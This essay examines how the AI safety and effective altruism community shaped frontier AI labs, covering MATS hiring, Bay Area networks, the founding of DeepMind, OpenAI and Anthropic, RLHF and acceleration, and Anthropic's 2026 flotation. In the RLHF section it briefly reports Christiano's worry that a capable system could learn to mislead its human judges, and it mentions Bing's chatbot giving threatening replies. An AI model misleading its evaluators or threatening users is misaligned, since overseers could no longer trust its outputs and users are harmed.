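AI safety employers rely heavily on personal connections when hiring. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that candidates benefited most from having worked with someone at the organisation or having a reference from a colleague whose judgement it trusted. These connections counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This was because senior researchers were scarce, and an organisation with nobody free to supervise a weak recruit can't risk hiring one, so it wants somebody it trusts to vouch for each candidate.

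That is good evidence for the middle of the chain, since a researcher who works near potential employers has more chances to earn such a reference. But the interviews also showed that frontier laboratories separate safety research from the work of building it into products, and that they mostly use their own engineers for the product work. The community's contacts are therefore more useful for joining a research team than for reaching the people who put safeguards into publicly released models.

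MATS is the hiring route with the most published numbers. It pairs fellows with experienced mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS reported that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. More than 200 were at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood and METR. In a later call, MATS counted 446 fellows in four years and again reported a figure of about 80 per cent, but did not limit it to alumni who graduated before 2025.

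The total of 200 combines laboratories, charities and a government institute, so it doesn't show how many alumni work for companies that build frontier models. The 80 per cent figure also relies on a broad definition of "working in AI safety". An earlier analysis of the programme's alumni found 49 per cent working or interning on alignment or control and 29 per cent doing alignment research independently. More than a third of this combined 78 per cent had no employer to influence from within.

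It is also unclear how many would have ended up in the field anyway, because MATS picks people who are already promising. It made around 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. Kidd, who helps to run MATS, has argued that many of the people it turns down are very capable and still can't find a better option. He thinks the right comparison is with junior researchers who get a grant and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. Since both groups live in a hub, that comparison measures the effect of the mentoring but not of the location.

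MATS alumni describe contacts as a large part of what they gained from the programme. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni what the programme had done for them. They most often mentioned research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three all help people become known and trusted, and together they had 75 mentions, though one person could give several answers. Alumni chose whether to reply, and those with good jobs were probably more willing to.

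Some alumni go on to make models more capable, and estimates of how many vary widely:

- The earlier alumni analysis found 1.4 per cent working or interning on AI capabilities.
- Someone who went through the profiles of about 650 people from nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS, put roughly 30, or 4.5 per cent, at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams. Not all of these need be improving models.
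- MATS's later career data gave eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80 per cent work in safety, this implies 80 ÷ 8, or 10 per cent, in capabilities.

Defenders of the programme reply that even a much worse split would help, because so few people work on safety. In one made-up example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters and that safety work does not itself speed up AI progress. A critic disputed the second assumption, arguing that techniques that make today's models reliable also make them more useful, and so may hasten much stronger models that the same techniques can't control. If the critic is right, alumni in safety jobs could still be adding to the danger, which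 a count of job titles would not show.

MATS also operates in London, which gives a rough test of whether any of this needs the Bay Area. During an extension programme in 2024, MATS arranged a formal visit to DeepMind's offices, where fellows met leading safety researchers and pitched projects to them. Fellows could also go to regular talks at LISA, a shared London office for AI safety. The speakers came from groups such as Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models and that MATS alumni helped to found. So London also has a shared office, introductions and a way into a laboratory.

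London fellows are near a frontier laboratory, DeepMind, so London is not evidence that closeness is unnecessary. It does suggest that the Bay Area is not the only place that can provide that closeness, and anyone hoping to work with DeepMind's London staff is probably better off in London than in Berkeley. Comparing the later jobs of Berkeley and London fellows would be a better test, but an imperfect one, because mentors' preferences decide where fellows go, and a fellow with a mentor at DeepMind has a better chance of being hired there, whichever city the fellow is in.

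### What closeness costs

People who train, hire and befriend each other may come to share assumptions that nobody tests. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping circles, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one community in which recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other. They examined web forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A newcomer can learn from the same few organisations how great the danger from AI is, which career would reduce it and what counts as good research on it.

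This describes how a belief spreads but doesn't settle whether it is true, since physicists also train the people who will later judge their work. It is also only partly an argument against Berkeley, because forums, forecasts and prizes work largely online, so members who moved away could take the same assumptions with them. Berkeley probably adds friendships and shared homes among colleagues who might disagree.

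Checks by outsiders could correct shared mistakes, but they seem to be rare in AI safety. Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result, though nine discussed their limitations properly. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and one person classified all the papers. The study also didn't compare them with papers from other parts of AI, so it can't show that the alignment community does worse than other AI researchers.

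Friendships also complicate grantmaking. Lightcone says that about half of the people who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of its few remaining large funders, usually have to stand aside from its applications because they are friends with its staff. The rule sensibly guards against favouritism, but the number of people it excludes shows how hard it is, in a small field, to find a judge who knows the work but not the people. Hiring managers who rely on trusted references have the same difficulty.

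Jobs and homes can depend on the same few people. Many rationalists have lived in group houses, and MATS provides its fellows with housing and mentors, whose references help them find work. Someone in this position who quarrels with one well-connected person could lose a home, a reference and several friends.

The most serious reports concern sexual misconduct. In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that seven women with ties to effective altruism described experiences ranging from harassment to assault. Several said the community's response had upset them as much as the original conduct. The article linked the problem to members mixing work with housing and sex, and to the movement's overlap with the Bay Area's male-dominated technology world. Not all of the reported misconduct happened in California, and seven accounts can't establish whether it is more common in EA than in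 other groups of young professionals. But they show why a woman whose employer and friends belong to the same circle may find it hard to complain.

Friendship may also discourage people from criticising laboratories. A researcher who needs a reference from someone at Anthropic has a reason to keep quiet about the company, and so does anyone who shares a house with its staff. Some members of the community still criticise laboratories publicly, as in the forum post on Anthropic's candour, but it is hard to tell how many hold back, because people who decide not to publish a criticism rarely leave a record of it. Of the drawbacks of closeness, this one affects leverage most directly, because if friendship does keep critics quiet, the community puts less pressure on the laboratories.

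### Whether the Bay Area should be the default

The forum debate about the East Coast began with a proposal to centre American EA there. The proposer argued that the East Coast has more of the leading universities, suits work on biosecurity and US policy better, and would be quicker for most people to reach, but accepted that AI safety groups might be best placed in the Bay Area. A critic replied that people who recruit at universities can live near them, and that this gives no one else a reason to move.

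Readers disagreed more sharply about AI. One thought that anyone who put AI first had an overwhelming case for keeping the main hub in the Bay Area, to influence the leading laboratories and recruit their researchers. Another replied that DeepMind is mostly in London, that Google and Meta spread their research over many sites, and that only one of the top 20 universities for AI in a well-known ranking is in the Bay Area. These points count against the claim that AI research happens mainly around San Francisco, but less against the narrower claim about influence, because the people who decide what OpenAI and Anthropic release are mostly there.

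Groups in other cities have complained for years that Berkeley takes their best people. *Changes in Community Dynamics* revisits its author's 2018 complaint, made when some rationalists elsewhere found recruitment to Berkeley aggressive. The author had since accepted the concentration, because AI had become more urgent and reorganising the whole community would distract from it, but still worried that if the Bay Area hired local organisers faster than their groups could replace them, those groups might fail and stop sending new people to the Bay Area.

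A reader in Philadelphia had once thought that some people had a duty to stay put so that local groups didn't empty out, but had begun to doubt that the few who stayed did much for the others. Open Philanthropy's survey gives more reason to worry about the hub drawing people away, since university groups are one of its main sources of recruits and it would lose that source if it emptied them.

Moving away from the Bay Area would not fix all of its faults. One member found Boston more relaxed because the Bay Area has a clear elite of people with access to the best shared offices, but expected a similar hierarchy to form in Boston as soon as it had such an office and enough people who wanted to get in.

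If closeness matters mainly for starting relationships, as Clancy argues, people can benefit from it without moving to Berkeley permanently. They could spend a few months there on a fellowship and take their contacts home, which would also mean local groups lose fewer people. This would probably work for research partnerships. It would work less well for someone who hopes to change a laboratory's plans, because the chance to comment on a draft policy or recommend a friend for a safety team can come at short notice and may go to whoever is around that week.

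## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether the community sped AI up

The community may have had its largest influence on AI before any lab had a safety policy. People who feared AI, or who knew people who did, helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies brought powerful AI closer, the community may have increased the risk it wanted to reduce.

### DeepMind and the introduction to Thiel

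In 2010, when few investors cared about AI, Demis Hassabis and two colleagues, all living in Britain, were looking for money to build a machine that could do anything a brain can do. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a technology investor in San Francisco, whose firm invested about £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backer.

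Accounts differ on where Hassabis and Thiel met. Metz and colleagues describe a cocktail party at Thiel's town house. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, places the meeting at the annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. The Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* also places the introduction at that conference, the Singularity Summit, and adds that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had introduced him to Yudkowsky there. A conference with a party afterwards would fit all three accounts, and the two fuller accounts agree on Yudkowsky's role.

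This is the best-documented case of the community's location mattering. Yudkowsky's institute had moved to the Bay Area in 2005 partly to be near donors, and it would have been less likely to know Thiel if it had been based in Oxford. But Hassabis says he spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to use chess to catch Thiel's interest. Someone that determined might have reached Thiel another way or found another investor, though perhaps not soon. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Britain had no Silicon Valley and hardly any venture capital when Hassabis started a games company in the late 1990s, but this is weak evidence about venture funding there in 2010.

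The founders did not need to be in California to build DeepMind. Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to the AI Book Review newsletter's *Book Review* of Mallaby's book, but Hassabis recalled that London let DeepMind hire Europe's best researchers without attracting attention. The founders kept the headquarters there when they sold the company to Google in 2014. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Hassabis was still very happy to stay in April 2026.

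### What started OpenAI

The usual account of OpenAI's founding begins in July 2015, when Elon Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, argued at Musk's birthday celebration in Napa Valley about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI was founded that December.

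The founders' emails show that the plan came earlier. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman and in OpenAI's blog posts. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". On 24 June he proposed a laboratory of seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk answered "Agree on all" the same day, before the party. The quarrel may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but it did not give either man the idea. Both sides in a lawsuit have reasons to release messages selectively, but that is no reason to doubt the dates.

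The community plays only a minor part in this correspondence. Altman's June plan gave control to five people, including Moskovitz, who was already funding GiveWell. By November the proposed board consisted of Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later. Dario Amodei, whom Metz and colleagues describe as having ties to effective altruism, was around when OpenAI was founded and joined in 2016.

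Musk's fear of AI did have a source close to the community. In about 2012 Hassabis visited SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there and destroyed them. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. He lost that position when Google bought the company.

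OpenAI therefore needed Silicon Valley's investors and engineers, who would have lived there without effective altruism. There is little sign that it needed the effective altruism community nearby. The community's ideas also reached the founders by email. In January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the published email warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger, and sent him a post from the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Within an hour Sutskever replied that OpenAI ought to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment for now. His answer reads like a view he already held, so the exchange shows that the community had access to OpenAI's leaders but is not evidence that it influenced them.

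### Why Amodei's group left

OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Amodei thought the deal made the company too commercial, according to Metz and colleagues, and he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman. The board did not, and Amodei and the other researchers left. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic, planning to build AI under much tighter controls.

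Amodei has said he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). To Vima reported in 2026 that the founders' reasons also included a struggle over power and credit. The Decoder adds that Amodei tried to limit the influence of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, over the company's language models, and felt left out of important occasions, such as a meeting with Barack Obama.

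The mixture of motives makes the community's effect harder to judge. A fight over credit could have split OpenAI even if nobody there had heard of effective altruism, but it probably would not have produced a company that recruited people by promising safety or found its first investors among people worried about AI.

Anthropic's founders mostly knew each other from working at OpenAI, though Amodei had known Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, since graduate school. Sharing an employer in San Francisco mattered more for these relationships than living near the community in Berkeley. The community may have mattered earlier, by sending safety researchers to OpenAI, where they became colleagues who could leave together.

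### The accusation and its authors

The best-known outside critic is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) accused the movement of steering AI research, in the name of safety, into a race to spread harmful systems.

Critics inside the community make a similar charge for a different reason. They mostly fear that a later system will kill everyone, so they object to anything that brings it sooner, whereas Gebru works on the harm that AI does to people now. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, blames safety researchers for the method that helped make ChatGPT a success. Others add that Amodei's circle scaled up OpenAI's models faster than some colleagues wanted, then founded a competitor.

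The accusation holds only if worry about AI drew people and money into building it that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, or the resulting companies made their rivals hurry, or safety research made AI more profitable. It also requires that people would have made some good use of the lost time.

### Fear as a reason to build

In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes how a safety project grew into GPT-3, the model that showed the industry what larger models could do. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams taught a simulated agent to do backflips by having people judge its attempts. Amodei wanted to move on to language models so that people could discuss values with the system they were correcting. Existing models were too weak for that, so he and Alec Radford, who had built OpenAI's first GPT, made larger ones.

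GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At the time, researchers considered a training run on a few dozen chips large, but Amodei wanted to use 10,000 at once. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and hold back the release, because a long lead would give it time to make the model safe.

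The usual reply is that someone else would have built the same thing soon after. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all backed the larger model for their own reasons. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, points out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and that Radford's idea of training it on large amounts of text had nothing to do with safety.

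However, Google had the transformer for years without making the same bet. Jeff Dean, its head of research, proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but Hao reports that its leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT alarmed them. DeepMind also fell behind because it underestimated scaling in about 2019, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Since the two strongest competitors had the people and the ideas but lacked the conviction, Amodei's group probably made very large language models arrive sooner, though this evidence doesn't show how much sooner.

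The conviction also spread when safety staff changed employers. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI in San Francisco, joined DeepMind in London in October 2019. According to Hao, he circulated a memo there on the benefits of larger language models. After GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into these models.

### Giving rivals a reason to hurry

OpenAI's early emails are unusually direct evidence that a company founded for safety can add to a race. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he wanted to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency". His fear of what DeepMind would do if it won made him want OpenAI to move faster.

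Some of the competition only moved researchers between laboratories. But higher pay also draws new people into a field, and Musk's messages were about quick results as well as hiring.

Anthropic's founders felt a similar pressure. Amodei's team had found that models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. One person who left with him told Hao that this put them "on a clock", because catching up would get more expensive each year. So a group that thought AI was advancing dangerously fast had a reason to start competing immediately.

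Anthropic's next decision counts partly in its favour. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google rushed out a rival. Anthropic had given up the chance to start the chatbot boom, somewhat to its own disadvantage, which is better evidence of sincerity than any statement of its values.

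Anthropic did not stay behind for long. In a 2023 presentation to investors, it proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July it offered a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT could, and in October 2024 it was among the first to release a model that could operate a computer. Neither product was far ahead of its rivals, but competitors have to respond to a good product whatever its maker's reasons for selling it.

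### Learning from human feedback

The sharpest dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and a second model learns to predict these preferences. Training then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano, Amodei and others published an early version in 2017, in which an agent learned simulated tasks from human judgements on less than 1 per cent of what it did.

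In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF. He expected it to fail eventually, because a capable system could learn to mislead the people who judge it. But most researchers he knew thought learning from costly human judgement was impractical, so they weren't working on better versions. He wanted a basic version to exist so that people could find its faults by experiment and try to fix them. His colleagues had applied it to language models by 2019, and his team later refined it until it seemed ready for use in products.

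In the discussion below the essay, Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which the public had mostly ignored, and ChatGPT, which set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. More than two years had passed between the two, and he said no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in that time except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in more capable AI.

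Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy for anyone to use and people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written sample conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. He cited two successive versions of GPT-3, only the later of which used full RLHF, and judged the difference between them real but modest.

Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known in early 2023 for threatening and erratic replies, settled the matter. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that this made it commercially hopeless, but his belief about the training rested on another writer's guess. Someone else in the discussion pointed to Character.AI, a popular service whose chatbots seemed to get their personalities mostly from sample dialogue and written instructions. Character.AI might have used RLHF too, however,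 so neither product gives a clean comparison.

One objection to the defence is that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. A defender of RLHF can't treat the commercial gains as inevitable and credit the community with the research gains, unless there is some reason why only the commercial gains would have come anyway. Christiano offers a partial reason, which is that companies adopt whatever makes products work, whereas few people outside the community would have used RLHF as a step towards supervising systems more capable than themselves.

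He also thinks it's unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them.

### The case for building a frontier laboratory

Founders worried about AI have consistently built it because they believe that someone will build it anyway and that they would take more care. DeepMind's founders held this view in 2010. Altman expressed it in his first email to Musk, and Amodei held it when he scaled up GPT.

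Frontier laboratories have advantages over outsiders. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, which a laboratory can study before release and an outsider may never see. A laboratory also decides how its own products behave. Joe Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he changed jobs to help design Claude's character. At a grant-maker, he could only have recommended a design to someone else.

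A successful company can also set norms. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a rival's precautions because customers, staff or governments come to expect them. Anthropic's safety framework is the main example. The argument is strongest if safety helps sales, and Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" of this kind, since businesses value trust and reliability. But this supports part of the critics' case, because if safety work sells more AI, it also funds building more of it.

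The harder problem is that frontier models cost more than idealistic donors can pay, and whoever pays expects a return. Hassabis used to tell his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, because he believed that was the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous, but he sold it to Google four years after founding it. OpenAI made its deal with Microsoft after four years as well, and Anthropic took billions from Amazon and Google after two. A laboratory that turns down such money falls behind and may lose the influence that justified building it.

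Such founders can still win some concessions. Facebook offered DeepMind's founders more money for the company than Google did, but they chose Google because it agreed not to use the technology for military purposes and to let an independent board oversee it. Boards may not be able to hold a company to such terms, but founders without these worries would probably have taken the larger offer.

### How much time

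Nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the community. Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which was that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent. Four years is about 1,460 days, so 0.3 per cent would be:

0.003 × 1,460 ≈ 4 days

This agrees with his estimate of "a few days". He had an obvious interest in giving a low number, but he doesn't seem to have been hiding his role, since he also placed himself among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI.

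Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing about ChatGPT than their opening positions suggested. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano found this plausible and thought it might bring general AI forward by one to two weeks. Habryka thought this money sped up general AI three to five times as much as other AI spending, because more of it went towards building such systems directly. Neither man combined these guesses, but multiplying them gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, which would raise his average estimate.

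A harsher critic within the community guesses that OpenAI brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. Powerful AI could still arrive only weeks early, because if companies had ignored language models for longer, chips would have gone on improving and developers could have caught up quickly once they noticed. Christiano counts this rapid catch-up as a reason to prefer early, gradual progress, because sudden jumps give people less time to react. The critic objects that the boom itself caused Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips, so without it developers would have had less spare computing power for catching up.

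The length of the delay decides whether the community did good or harm. Suppose that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *r* percentage points, that the community brought powerful AI forward by *t* years, and that having its members inside the laboratories lowers the chance by *s* points. Its effect on the risk is then:

change in risk = *r* × *t* − *s*

With invented values of *r* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, an acceleration of ten weeks (0.19 years) changes the risk by 0.19 − 0.5, a fall of about 0.3 points. An acceleration of two years changes it by 2 − 0.5, a rise of 1.5 points. The break-even point is six months. The community has a real effect on AI in both cases, but in the second it would have done better not to get involved.

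People also disagree about how much it matters if AI arrives a year sooner. Christiano thinks speeding AI up by a week in 2018 did little harm because few people were doing anything about the risk then, and he expects most useful safety work to happen once systems are close to being dangerous. On that view, the main question is whether the early acceleration also shortened that later period. By September 2026, Amodei, who once wanted to scale as fast as possible, was arguing for a slowdown, so he evidently thinks time is now scarce.

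The community's presence in the Bay Area explains only part of any acceleration. Yudkowsky's introduction probably got DeepMind funded sooner, which in turn gave Musk something to fear. Safety researchers at OpenAI contributed more, by developing RLHF and helping to build GPT-3. Some of them would have moved to San Francisco for such a job wherever the community had settled. Others may have joined because they already lived nearby and had friends there. If so, the community's closeness to OpenAI gave it a voice in the company but also brought the company some of its best engineers.

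## Grants, early investment and the wealth from Anthropic's flotation

A donor who worries about AI can pay for research that nobody else would fund, or for lobbying and campaigns. Money can also buy influence inside a laboratory, through a board seat or voting shares, but only while the laboratory needs the money. Effective altruist donors had that chance for about five years. By late 2026 the money was flowing the other way, and Anthropic's founders and staff had promised charities far more than those donors ever gave to laboratories.

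### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. It was general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership in which Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, acknowledged in its record of the grant that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art.

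Some people thought this was a high price for a board seat. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, its real gain was the endorsement of a major safety funder. But the $30 million probably did matter to OpenAI. Its backers had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the non-profit collected only about $130 million in donations, and $30 million is 23 per cent of that.

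However, OpenAI does not seem to have been desperate for the money. According to one recollection in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal. A commenter there also rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. The commenter is plainly right, since OpenAI had launched 15 months before the grant.

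According to the same comment, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, though it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. The comment gives no example of a decision that came out differently because of him, and he had left the board by the time it dismissed Altman in 2023. There is therefore little evidence that the grant bought influence, although it clearly bought access.

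The grant may also have done some harm. Karnofsky has said that his seat on OpenAI's board was a way to help with its governance at a crucial early time. He has also accepted that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. If the grant, which was for general support, sped up that progress even a little, his work on the board had to make up for the harm.

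### Paying for research

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion to good causes since 2014, according to an Associated Press story that KSL carried in November 2026. That averages roughly $650 million a year, but the total covers global health, animal welfare and the EA movement itself as well as AI safety.

Acknowledgements in research papers give a better idea of Open Philanthropy's role in AI safety. The 2026 project that sorted papers from the three main machine-learning conferences also recorded which funders the safety papers acknowledged. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120 of them, while the next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appeared in 10 and 8. Open Philanthropy, which is based in San Francisco, therefore accounts for most of the philanthropic support that the project could find, though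 only about 5 per cent of the safety papers mention it.

A paper that acknowledges a funder might have been published without its money. If universities or companies would have paid for 70 per cent of those 120 papers, for example, Open Philanthropy's money added 36. The proportion is unknown, but other charitable funders were so much smaller that they could hardly have replaced Open Philanthropy's money. The count also excludes grants that don't lead to conference papers, such as those for training programmes, policy work and office space.

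Funding research gives a donor only indirect leverage over a laboratory, which can adopt the findings or ignore them. But the donor does not need the laboratory's permission to fund the research. A grant to a university group can produce a new way to test models even if every laboratory would rather not have one.

### What the early investors could vote on

In 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million and included Moskovitz. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, has long funded work on AI risk. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* names FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research as investors.

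FTX made the largest investment in Anthropic of anyone linked to EA, but its shares carried no votes, so it had no formal say in how the company was run. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

The first funding round probably mattered more for getting Anthropic started than for anything the company did later. Its founders had just built GPT-3 and might have raised ordinary venture capital instead, but those investors would probably have pressed them harder for early revenue. Backers who worried about AI may have made it easier for Anthropic to hold back the first Claude in 2022. That is speculation, since there is no sign that any investor had a part in the decision.

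The technology companies that came later invested far more. Fortune (2026) reported that Google owned roughly 14 per cent of Anthropic by June 2026 and that its contract capped the stake at 15 per cent. The stake was worth about $135 billion at Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion. In April, Google had also promised to invest up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. The full amount would be over 1,300 times what Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI. Amazon holds a mixture of preferred stock and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Its stake is harder to value because the conversion terms are undisclosed.

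These holdings do not seem to carry much voting power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, Class A shares have one vote each and Class N shares have none. Class N holders are "primarily strategic business partners", a description that fits Google and Amazon. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. On those matters, Tallinn, Moskovitz's non-profit and every other Class A shareholder together could not outvote the founders if the founders agreed. The Class F share does not have that majority in votes on the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects.

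Google and Amazon have a different kind of influence, because they supply computing power that Anthropic needs to train and run its models. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, and lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft among the suppliers. Suppliers this large can bargain over prices and delivery dates. Shareholders who only care about safety have nothing similar to withhold, since Anthropic has already spent their money.

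### What Anthropic's owners have promised

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. This gave several large promises to charity a market value, which the table shows at the offer price of $83 a share.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients |
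|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic |
| Company's matching of employees' gifts | about $46 billion | Employees, through the gifts they make |
| Employees' own pledges | about $20 billion | Each employee |

The founders' promise is the largest. If 80 per cent of their equity is worth $112 billion, all of it is worth $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion for each of the seven. Keeping the promise would hardly affect their influence over Anthropic, because, according to Mint, a founder can sell or give away up to 98 per cent of the shares held at the flotation before losing a vote in the Class F share.

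The Public Benefit Fund, by contrast, belongs to Anthropic. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to the fund. The board may add a further 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, starting at $124.50 a share. Anthropic set the fund up as a wholly owned limited liability company instead of a charity so that it could choose between different forms of giving. This structure also frees the fund from the rule that private foundations in the United States must pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

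Employees can pledge shares to causes they choose, and Anthropic matches pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises an estimate by the news site TechCrunch. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of employees take part.

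TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. If *x* is the proportion of the pledged money that came from longer-serving staff, then:

3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 53 ÷ 23 ≈ 2.3

This gives *x* ≈ 0.65, so about two-thirds of the employees' pledges seem to come from people who joined early. Early employees may be the most likely to have ties to the community, but nobody has published a breakdown.

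TechCrunch's total of $156 billion is the sum of these two amounts and $80 billion for the fund. It leaves out the founders' own pledges and seems to use a share price of about $95. At $83, the total would be about $136 billion.

### How much might reach AI safety

These estimates of future giving assume that people keep their word and the shares hold their value. The founders' pledges are not binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

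By the Tuesday after the flotation, the share price had fallen below the offer price, Dagens PS reported, and the company was worth a little over $1 trillion. It had been valued at $1.5 trillion the week before, though the two figures may not be based on the same share count. The Public Benefit Fund holds 846,840,960 shares, so each one-dollar fall in the price reduces the value of its holding by about $850 million.

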